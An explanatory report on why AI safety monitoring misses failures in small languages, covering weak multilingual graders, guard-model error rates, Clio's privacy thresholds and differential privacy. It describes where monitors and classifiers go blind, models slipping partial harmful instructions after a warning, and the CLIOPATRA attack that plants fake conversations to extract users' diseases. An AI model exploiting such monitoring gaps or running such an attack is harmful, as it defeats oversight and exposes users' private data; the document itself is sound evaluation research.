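For some conversations, no single label is right. People who speak several languages often code-switch, or mix languages within a conversation or sentence. The mother in Kano might ask her question in Hausa but copy the medicine's instructions in English, and there could easily be more English than Hausa. Even speakers disagree about some labels. *CommonLID*'s annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 web lines. The labels were two kinds of Arabic for 1,218 of these lines, and English and another language for 658. A developer could reduce this problem by labelling each message separately and allowing more than one language.

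A language identifier that learned a language in only one script has trouble with text in another, such as Hindi in Latin letters or Hausa in Ajami.

### How a weak grader can make a language look safer

The share of conversations that a grader flags depends on the true failure rate *p* and on the grader's own errors:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)$$

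Suppose a grader has a specificity of 0.999 in both English and a smaller language, but a sensitivity of 0.9 in English and only 0.4 in the smaller language. Failures occur in 1% of English conversations and 2% of conversations in the smaller language. Out of 100,000 English conversations, the grader flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 99 harmless conversations, for an observed rate of 1.0%. Out of 100,000 in the smaller language, it flags 800 of the 2,000 failures and 98 harmless conversations, for an observed rate of 0.9%, which is slightly lower than in English even though the true failure rate is twice as high.

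False alarms matter more when failures are rare. At a true rate of 0.05%, 100,000 conversations contain 50 failures. The English grader would flag 45 of them, along with about 100 harmless conversations. If its specificity in another language were 0.998 instead of 0.999, it would flag about 200 harmless conversations, and the failure rate in that language would appear much higher even if the true rate were the same.

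### How consistent graders are across languages

More evidence exists on whether graders are consistent than on whether they are right. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same questions and correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and 25 languages overall. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, and agreement was especially poor in low-resource languages.

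That average makes the verdicts look less consistent across languages than they were. When a judge gives almost every answer the same verdict, chance agreement is very high, so a few disagreements produce a low kappa. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading test, with a kappa of only 0.14. These two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, for judging summaries, but its verdicts there matched only about 79% of the time.

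All the answers in this study were correct, so the errors it found correspond to false alarms. The study can't show how often a judge would accept a wrong dose in Telugu or Swahili. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found similar consistency using a newer test, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.55 across six datasets. It warns that a judge can be consistently wrong.

Consistency also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that six judges' verdicts were more reliable across six languages for violence than for a category of misuse. A developer who checks a grader on violent content in Hausa therefore can't assume that it works equally well on medical advice.

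Translating answers into English before grading them can change the result. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o label the same answers in their original language and in English translation. The labels matched 72.4% to 90.1% of the time, depending on the language and condition. In Igbo and Swahili, GPT-4o labelled more answers harmful after translation. GPT-4o may have missed harm in the original, or the translation may have made harmless text sound worse. The results also depended on the grader, as Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did in every lower-resource language in the study.

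### When people check the graders

Some recent graders agree closely with people. Zhang and colleagues compared their GPT-5.2 grader with two human evaluators on 300 answers in ten languages. Kappa averaged 0.87 overall and was 1.00 in Swahili. But each language had only 30 answers, and even with perfect agreement on all 30, the true rate of disagreement could be almost 10%. The same two people scored all ten languages, so they probably relied on translations for some of them.

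A good grader can sometimes handle mixed-language answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of languages. A program that searched for fixed phrases labelled under 1% of the study's answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Claude's result is encouraging, but English and Chinese both have a great deal of text, so it is little evidence of how well a grader would handle mixtures of Hausa and English.

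Incoherent answers are harder to score. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the same answers from a small Llama model. GPT-4o labelled 129 Swahili answers unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid, but it labelled no English answers invalid. The unsafe rate in Swahili is 41% if the invalid answers count as safe and 59% if they are excluded. Claude labelled only 71 Swahili answers invalid, so the number of answers to exclude also depends on the grader.

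In a joint government test led by Singapore, people at each participating institute checked an automated grader. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the grader was a promising baseline but still needed human oversight, especially for answers with mixed signals. In Swahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. A grader that gives too much weight to the warning could mark such an answer as safe.

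Researchers often skip these checks where they need them most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so none tested a judge in Hausa.

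### Safety classifiers and the languages they claim to cover

Companies can use a safety classifier to block a request or an answer immediately, so its errors affect users directly. The classifier can miss harmful content or wrongly stop a legitimate conversation.

Developers of safety classifiers report wide language coverage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that PolyGuard's developers claim 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's claim 119, and that much of the training data for such models is machine-translated. Developers can claim coverage of a language without training the classifier on safety examples in it. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier for 100 languages that its developers trained on 13, on the assumption that it would also work in similar languages.

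*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight safety classifiers and seven general models on conversations in ten African languages, including Hausa. The conversations were based on questions written by experts from six African countries. Models generated safety rules and two versions of each conversation, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 63.7 in English to 41.8 when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages, while PolyGuard's changed little, from 58.3 to 60.9.

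PolyGuard's score is stable but not good, because a program that flagged everything would score about 67 if half the conversations broke the rules, as the design suggests. The test is also hard for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard because they apply their own fixed categories of harm, and their developers did not train them specifically on African languages. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, so translation errors may also have lowered the scores.

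Models that could take the rules as input did better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 97.3 in English, 84.9 on African-language conversations with English rules, and 78.3 when the rules were in the African language too. The 120B version scored 95.1, 81.5 and 52.0 in the same three settings. Eleven of the 15 models did better with English rules, so a developer shouldn't assume that translating a grader's instructions will help. Abdullahi and colleagues also found large differences between African languages. With both rules and conversations in the local language, the models they selected for comparison misclassified 24% of Swahili cases and 44% of Nyanja cases.

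Classifiers can also miss harm in widely spoken languages when the harm depends on local rules. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated requests from AI regulations in 13 language settings, including Turkish, Korean and Canadian French. When the requests sounded like professional or official inquiries, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 4% of the unsafe ones and PolyGuard caught 21%. Many of these requests break rules that the two classifiers were not designed to enforce, and the researchers were introducing their own competing classifier, trained on similar data.

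The same researchers ran an existing test of code-switched requests. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 0.56 on this test and 0.77 on the MultiJail prompts, while PolyGuard had 0.81 and 0.78. So code-switching seems to be a problem for some classifiers but not all.

### Two guard models in eleven languages

In the most detailed recent comparison, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston ran five open systems, including Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard, on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test cases. One set contained about 140 hateful statements per language with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The other contained harmless statements that look like hate, such as a person quoting an insult to object to it. The table gives the error rates on both sets.

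| Language | Hate missed by Qwen3Guard-8B | Hate missed by PolyGuard | Harmless cases flagged by Qwen3Guard-8B | Harmless cases flagged by PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
| Dutch | 10.0% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Italian | 11.4% | 1.4% | 26.1% | 59.1% |
| French | 12.1% | 5.0% | 30.3% | 63.0% |
| Portuguese | 12.3% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
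| German | 15.9% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 65.4% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Romanised Hindi | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

Both models missed far more hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in the other languages, although PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi. PolyGuard also flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except romanised Hindi.

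Both models flag the fewest harmless cases in romanised Hindi because they flag fewer cases of every kind in it, including harmful ones. False alarms alone would therefore give the wrong impression that both models handle romanised Hindi best.

A stricter or looser setting would not fix this. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each model gave a hateful case a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. PolyGuard did so 87% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi. The figures for Qwen3Guard-8B were 84%, 59% and 54%. On a comparable measure, native speakers got 99%, 86% and 92%, so people could tell most of the cases apart.

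A larger model helped mainly where the smaller one was already better. In the nine other languages, the average score rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) to 81% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The score rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in romanised Hindi. An older toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the romanised Hindi hate, which suggests that the script is not an insurmountable problem, but that classifier also flagged 57.7% of the harmless cases.

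The differences in missed hate between languages are too large to be due to chance. The gap between Qwen3Guard-8B's best and worst languages was 68.6 points. If the model had missed hate at the same rate in every language, random variation would have produced a gap of about 23.5 points. For both models, the differences in false alarms were no larger than chance would produce.

These rates do not show how often the models would make mistakes in ordinary traffic. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, and both models were designed to judge requests to an AI assistant, not to moderate hate speech. The researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops a different kind of detection system, but they used public tests and released their code and results. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the way Hausa is, so gaps may well be larger for smaller languages.

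### Finding failures from unhappy users

Graders and classifiers look for problems described in advance. OpenAI has also tried to find unknown problems from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse. The models then decide whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quote the evidence and rate the severity of the problem from 0 to 7. They then group similar cases and summarise them.

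Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, ran the code and reported that it had deleted all their data. The problem would have been hard to spot before the user complained. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

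The models reviewed conversations in several languages, but Sheahan does not report accuracy for any of the languages. The method would find fewer failures in a community where people show displeasure less openly, and this might not show in the twofold figure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a failure. In one language, users show displeasure in 30% of the failed conversations and 15% of the others. The search then selects about 1,500 conversations, including 30 with failures, so the failure rate among selected conversations is about 2%, twice the overall rate of 1%. In another language, users show displeasure half as often in both groups. The search selects about 760 conversations, including 15 with failures, so the rate is still about 2%, but half as many failures reach the next step.

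Users might also leave without comment, or switch to English to complain. A model could misread polite wording as satisfaction. It is an open question whether any of this happens in ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI could test it by having native speakers look for displeasure in a random sample of failed conversations from each language. Even detecting displeasure perfectly would not catch the wrong dose of fever syrup, because the mother had no reason to be unhappy with the answer.

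### How many native-speaker labels are enough

If a developer knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity in a language, it can work backwards from the observed rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the smaller language in the earlier example, an observed rate of 0.898% gives (0.00898 − 0.001) / 0.399 = 2%, the true rate.

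The correction doesn't work for a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that check automated transactions, points out that an observed rate of zero gives no upper limit on the true rate without separate human labels. A grader with low sensitivity can also greatly undercount failures. If it catches only one failure in five and raises no false alarms, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%.

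In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity from failures that people have labelled. The next table shows how precise the corrected rate would be if the grader caught 40% of those failures and the observed rate and specificity were known.

| Labelled failures | 95% interval for sensitivity | Corrected failure rate | Random conversations to read at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% to 61% | 1.3% to 3.7% | 1,000 |
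| 100 | 31% to 50% | 1.6% to 2.6% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 1.8% to 2.3% | 20,000 |

A speaker who reads 1,000 random conversations and finds 20 failures can estimate the failure rate directly, at 1.3% to 3.1%, without a grader. So the correction is most useful when a developer measures the grader's sensitivity once and applies it to later weeks or other models. This works only if the grader's accuracy stays about the same. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that extra labels don't remove that assumption. In its example, with 48 labels for each of two test conditions, the interval for the corrected difference ran from about −15 to +20 percentage points.

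Another option is to have speakers read every flagged conversation and a sample of the rest, but this saves very little human work if the grader is weak. Suppose a language has 10,000 conversations a week and 200 failures. A grader with 40% sensitivity flags about 90 conversations, 80 of them real failures. If speakers read those 90 and 1,000 unflagged ones, they can estimate the failure rate as 1.5% to 2.9%. Reading 1,090 conversations at random would be almost as good, giving 1.3% to 3.0%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the same amount of reading would narrow the range to about 1.9% to 2.6%.

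Reading random conversations takes too long when failures are rare. At a rate of 0.05%, speakers would have to read about 40,000 conversations to find 20 failures. Hausa-speaking health workers could instead take 100 correct answers about medicine, change the dose in each, and see how many the grader catches. This would measure sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, although real mistakes may be harder to spot than invented ones. To check for false alarms, the developer could run the grader on several thousand ordinary conversations, and speakers would need to read only the ones it flagged.

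Checking language labels takes far less work. If speakers read 200 conversations labelled Hausa and found that 18 were in Hausa, the true share of Hausa conversations under that label would be between about 6% and 14%. This is precise enough to show that the label is useless for a quota. The readers also need to know the relevant dialect and subject, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* advises researchers to document both.

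Comparing languages fairly requires a similar number of labeled cases in each. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if the normal error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. With only 100 cases in each of ten languages, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about nine points on average, even if the system's true error rate were the same in every language.

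These numbers apply to one grader and one kind of failure. To test each of 20 graders on 100 failures in each of 50 small languages, a developer would need 100,000 labelled failures, so it would have to start with the failures that could do the most harm, such as wrong doses of medicine.

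## How privacy thresholds remove small clusters

Even after a grader flags a failure in Hausa, an aggregation threshold can hide it if its cluster is too small. Anthropic's Clio, renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, is the best-documented system that uses such thresholds.

The discarded clusters are missing mainly from research and published findings. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, such as finding accounts that break its rules, it does not apply a minimum cluster size. The few employees with access to those runs can therefore see small clusters, but grouping by topic can still hide a problem in one language.

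### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a random sample of Claude conversations and processes it in five steps, described here as they worked in 2024:

1. A small, fast model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which languages appear. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Open-ended answers are in English, run to two sentences at most and leave out proper nouns.
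2. Another model turns each of these short summaries into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses the numbers to sort the summaries into clusters.
3. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. The larger model arranges the clusters under broader headings.
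5. Analysts browse the clusters on a map or in a tree, and can see how each one breaks down by language or another facet.

Four privacy layers operate along the way, and each can affect small groups.

| Privacy layer | What it does | Possible effect on a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | The model leaves out private details | The name of a town or language drops out |
| Minimum cluster size | Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations | The whole cluster disappears |
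| Cluster descriptions | The model again leaves out private details | The description becomes more general |
| Audit | A model rates each description for privacy and removes those that fail | A cluster that points to a small community disappears, whatever its size |

Anthropic's broad definition of private information includes details that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. The auditing model accepts a description that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, but not one that points to a single village. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the conversations and 1.5% of their summaries contained private information by this standard. None of the final cluster descriptions did, according to the same auditing model.

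Anthropic has not published the minimum number of accounts or conversations a cluster must contain. The 2024 paper also omits the number of clusters, because abusers could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go undetected. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which describes a pilot with outside researchers, also mentions minimums without giving figures.

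### Deleted or absorbed

Suppose a sample contains 60 Swahili conversations about crop pests from 45 accounts, and a cluster needs at least 50 accounts (an invented figure). If these conversations form their own cluster, Clio deletes it. According to Anthropic's appendix, the company also merges clusters that are too small, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

The Swahili conversations might never form their own cluster, because Clio groups English summaries by topic. The summary of a Swahili question about maize pests would look much like the summary of the same question in Spanish or English, so they would all join a worldwide cluster on farming. If that cluster has 3,000 conversations, the Swahili ones make up 2% of it. The model reads 50 summaries before writing the cluster's title. On average, one of them would come from a Swahili conversation, and about 36% of the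 time none would. The title would probably be something like "Advise on growing crops and controlling pests", since Anthropic instructs the model to describe most of the cluster rather than one or two conversations.

Absorbing a small cluster into a larger one does less damage than deleting it. The 60 conversations still count towards the farming total, and they can help to reveal a failure that occurs in every language. But if Claude recommends a pesticide mixture that is too strong only in Swahili, neither the cluster's title nor its total will show it.

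A breakdown by language could recover some of this information. Clio records the language of each conversation, and Anthropic used this to find topics that were unusually common in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. But in the data it shares with outsiders, Anthropic also hides any combination of categories with too few users. The combination of "farming" and "Swahili" would be hidden because its 45 users fall below the hypothetical minimum of 50.

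A cluster of failures would be even smaller. The sample size needed for it to reach the minimum, on average, is:

$$N = \frac{M}{x \, t \, p}$$

Here *M* is the minimum number of conversations, *x* is the language's share of traffic, *t* is the topic's share of conversations in that language, and *p* is the failure rate within the topic. Suppose Hausa has 0.01% of the traffic, 5% of Hausa conversations concern children's medicine, and the model gives a wrong dose in 10% of those. With a minimum of 50, a cluster of wrong doses would appear only in a sample of 100 million conversations, and a cluster on children's medicine as a whole would require 10 million. Each study in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations, which would include only about 25 in Hausa across all topics.

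Chance can also decide whether a small topic survives. According to the appendix, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and variations in Claude's wording can split one topic across several clusters. A topic with 60 users would pass a 50-user minimum in one run but disappear in another that split it in half. Clio also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a mother asks for help with a school form and then about fever syrup, Clio might count the conversation only under school forms.

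### A validation in 15 languages

Anthropic tested whether Clio works equally well across languages. Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad subjects, divided about evenly among 15 languages, and Clio then tried to reconstruct the subjects. The share of conversations it put in the right category was highest in English (95.4%), followed by Ukrainian, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, French, Russian, Hindi, Portuguese, Catalan, Armenian, Arabic, Afrikaans, Turkish and Georgian (92.7%).

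The list is more varied than in many tests because it includes Armenian, Catalan and Georgian, which have far fewer speakers than English or Hindi. But it does not include Hausa, Swahili or Yoruba. Even among the tested languages, the error rate was higher in Georgian (7.3%) than in English (4.6%). Claude also wrote the test conversations, so they may have been clearer than real messages, which can contain slang, spelling mistakes or several languages.

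The test could not reveal absorption, because it scored absorption as a success. For example, if Clio put a Georgian conversation about investments into a worldwide cluster on financial planning, the test counted that as correct. Each language also had about 1,300 conversations, so none was as rare as Hausa is in real traffic. The results are good evidence that Clio can summarise these 15 languages and sort conversations by subject, but they are little evidence of whether an analyst would notice a problem that occurs in only one of them.

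### What safety runs can miss

Safety runs use a separate version of Clio. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised employees can link its results to individual accounts. These runs skip both the minimum cluster size and the audit of cluster descriptions. They have uncovered networks of automated accounts whose individual conversations looked harmless, including one network that wrote keywords to manipulate search engines.

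Skipping the minimum keeps small clusters from being deleted, but it does not separate the Swahili conversations from the worldwide cluster. Suppose Claude rates how concerning each conversation is from 1 to 5, as it does in some runs. If all 60 Swahili conversations score 5 and the other 2,940 score 1, the cluster's average is only 1.08. Anthropic left clusters with averages below 1.75 out of one chart of its results to make it easier to read. For the cluster to reach that average, almost 19% of its conversations would need to score 5 if the rest scored 1.

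Anthropic has also used these ratings to find errors in its safety classifiers. It compared each cluster's average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged, and treated Claude's rating as correct. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements helped identify missed content and false alarms. But this comparison would not reveal a danger in Swahili conversations if Claude and the classifier both missed it.

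The wrong dose of fever syrup is a different problem, because a summary of the mother's request would say that she asked about medicine for a child, not that the answer was wrong. Anthropic could ask Claude to look for mistakes instead, but its published accuracy figures cover summaries of topics, not judgements about Claude's own behaviour. Anthropic warns in the appendix that if a question assumes something went wrong, Claude will find a problem, however minor, in every conversation. It therefore recommends letting Claude answer that nothing is notable.

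Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Rare topics may also end up in poorly matched clusters. This is likely to happen more often with a small language, since a pattern common within it can still be rare in the whole sample.

One remedy is to select a language before clustering. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio only on those. Doing the same for Hausa would keep Hausa conversations from being grouped with English ones. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so clustering 10,000 Hausa conversations would cost about $5. Finding them in the full traffic would cost more. None of the safety runs in the 2024 Clio paper focused on a single language.

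### How differential privacy sets a minimum

Clio relies on a chosen minimum and on models' judgement. Differential privacy instead starts with a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and calculates the minimum from that limit. For any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, a method *M* must satisfy:

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

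*S* is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely one person's data can make a result. At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7. δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit.

This rule affects which groups a company may publish. If only one person asked about a topic, listing the topic in a report would reveal that the person was in the data. Statisticians call the choice of which groups to release private partition selection. *SHIP* (2026), a study of methods for finding patterns in text, notes that most earlier work on discovering categories releases only the categories that pass this selection.

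In a simple version, the company counts the users in each topic and adds random noise to the count. It publishes the topic only if the result reaches a threshold *T*. With noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the bell curve, the chance of publishing a topic with one user is:

$$\frac{1}{2} e^{-\varepsilon(T-1)}$$

Setting this chance equal to δ gives the threshold:

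$$T = 1 + \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{2\delta}\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is about 14 users. The noise makes the cutoff gradual, so the company would publish a topic with 10 users less than 1% of the time, one with 14 users 44% of the time, and one with 17 users 97% of the time.

Suppose 300 people use an assistant in Igala and each asks about one of 40 topics. If they divide evenly, each topic has seven or eight users. There is a 97% chance that the company publishes nothing, even though 300 is more than 20 times the threshold.

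If users were distributed unevenly, some topics would pass the threshold. If four topics had 60, 40, 30 and 20 users, the company would almost certainly publish all four. The other 36 topics would share the remaining 150 people, about four per topic, and would almost certainly be removed. The results would then omit half of the users, the ones with less common needs.

The calculation assumes that each person counts towards only one topic. If each can count towards five, one person can affect five published results, so the method needs more noise and a higher threshold.

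| Privacy budget ε | Maximum change in a result's probability, ignoring δ | Threshold with one topic per person | Threshold with up to five topics per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 27 users | 148 users |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 14 users | 75 users |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 8 users | 38 users |
| 5 | 148 times | 4 users | 16 users |

Counting each person under several topics would not help the Igala speakers. If all 300 asked about five topics each, the average topic would have 37.5 users, half the threshold of 75 at ε = 1.

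The noise also makes small published counts less precise. At ε = 1 with one topic per person, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 users, which is 7% of a count of 20 but 0.07% of a count of 2,000.

### What Urania lost and kept

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Urania, Google's system for applying differential privacy to chatbot conversations. Urania first groups the conversations with a method that limits the influence of any single one. It then extracts up to five keywords from each conversation, counts them within each cluster and adds noise to the counts, so that only common keywords remain. Finally, a language model writes a description from those keywords, without access to the conversations.

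Knop and Liu compared Urania with a simplified imitation of Clio with no formal privacy protection. Urania covered fewer topics as the privacy budget got stricter, because it produced fewer and less precise clusters. However, models that judged the descriptions often preferred Urania's, by up to 70% in one comparison. Knop and Liu suggest that relying on common keywords made the descriptions more concise and focused.

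A preference for Urania's descriptions does not measure how many topics are missing, and a small community's topics could be among them. A focus on common keywords can also remove the detail that distinguishes a small group. One version of Urania chooses keywords from a list prepared from public data, so if the list had no word for a local crop or illness, the description could not mention it.

Urania's privacy benefit was measurable but modest in Google's own test. An attack that tried to determine whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data had little success against either system. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

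*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google has since gone beyond test data and used Urania to study real conversations in which people asked for images.

### The case for strict thresholds

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used an active attack and found much greater weaknesses in Clio. They ran a copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and added invented conversations about medical problems. The attacker, who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, planted fake conversations in the data and used Clio's published descriptions to infer the target's disease.

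When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% when guessing without Clio's output. When the attacker answered only if a description clearly matched, it extracted the disease in 17% of cases and was always right. The paper's headline figure of 65% is the equivalent result with Qwen models, which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions for.

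Clio's privacy layers did not stop the attack. Fake conversations count towards the minimum cluster size, and the auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. Urania resisted the attack better, even with a very loose privacy budget of ε = 25. The attacker's confident answers against it were right only 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop Urania, but the evidence of weaknesses in Clio's layers does not depend on the comparison between the two systems.

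The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Running Clio on 1,000 Hausa conversations alone would keep them from being absorbed into English clusters, but publishing the results might expose users more than publishing results from 100,000 conversations in many languages.

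Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. An attacker would not know in advance when a study was collecting data, and the fake conversations would have to survive random sampling, the minimum cluster size and human review. Before publishing results from the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified no one but did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic responded that it would raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies.

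Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, because it did not test an attacker who could plant large numbers of conversations. They also argue that publishing more results gives attackers more reason to try. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted criticises Anthropic for claiming strong protection without a thorough analysis of possible attacks, but says Clio may not need differential privacy if its results stay inside a secure company. Anthropic has since published cluster descriptions from the pilot, so that reason no longer applies to all of Clio's results.

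A higher minimum would make some attacks harder, but an attacker who can create enough accounts may still get past it. It would also delete more small clusters, which could include those of real Hausa speakers, who cannot add users to reach the minimum.

#### When a whole group is identifiable

Publishing a result can harm a community without identifying any individual. If a report showed that many people from one village had asked about a stigmatised disease, neighbours and employers might treat everyone from the village differently. Researchers call this a violation of group privacy. Anthropic's list of harms to avoid includes revealing sensitive information about the members of a recognisable religious congregation.

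Differential privacy does not prevent this harm, because it limits the effect of one person's data, and a pattern shared by 50 villagers barely depends on any one of them. At ε = 1, a topic with 50 users would almost certainly pass the 14-user threshold. Someone would still have to check whether the description identified the village, which is the purpose of Clio's audit.

A group with little traffic is not necessarily easy to identify. Suppose 20 people asked about the same illness in Hausa, and another 20 asked about it in a language with 500 speakers. A minimum cluster size treats the two groups alike, but revealing the language would narrow each user down to one of more than 80 million people in the first case and one of only 500 in the second.

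However, a large number of speakers does not guarantee privacy. If an attacker knows which Hausa speakers use the assistant, they only have to search among those users, who may number only a few thousand. The subject also matters, and Anthropic points out that narrowing a result to 20 people who like swimming is much less serious than narrowing it to 20 who want to end a relationship. A single minimum can therefore be stricter than necessary for Swahili questions about maize and too weak for medical questions in a language with 500 speakers.

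### Minimum counts in published statistics

Other publishers of data about AI use do disclose their minimums. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work, requires at least 200 conversations from a country and 100 from a region within a country, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026). Annamalai and colleagues note that, in its study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users.

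| Data | Published minimum |
|---|---|
| Clio | None disclosed |
| Anthropic Economic Index | 200 conversations per country, 100 per region |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use | 100 users |
| Daepp and Slaughter's study of Bing Copilot | 50 users per country |

These figures are not directly comparable, because one person can have many conversations. They also apply to places and topics rather than languages. The Economic Index's January 2026 data on Claude.ai use includes countries, regions, work tasks and several other categories, but not the language of the conversation. Nigeria could easily pass the minimum, but the data would not separate its Hausa conversations from its English ones. The index gives no country figures for traffic through Anthropic's API, so a Hausa health service built on Claude would not appear under Nigeria.

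The index puts conversations withheld for privacy under "not_classified", so readers can see that the named tasks do not cover every conversation. But this category also includes conversations that the software could not classify, so readers cannot tell how many were withheld for privacy.

Readers can sometimes work out a hidden small number from the numbers published with it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a report on a cluster of 100 conversations gives 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, so anyone can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Statistical offices often hide a second number to prevent this, so protecting one small group can also remove information about another.

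The U.S. Census Bureau has faced a similar choice with American Indian and Alaska Native tribes. After the 2010 census, its special tribal tables covered a tribe in a given area only if at least 100 people there reported belonging to it. For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy and published more detail for larger groups. At the national and state levels, it published only a population total for small groups and added breakdowns by age and sex for larger ones.

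A company could similarly publish the number of Hausa conversations and an overall failure rate, even if it had too few users to publish 40 separate topics. But the census is meant to count everyone, while a chatbot study covers only people who use the product, and often only a sample of them. A count of Hausa conversations would therefore be a poor guide to how many Hausa speakers need help with children's medicine.

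### Ways to keep more small groups

#### Longer time windows

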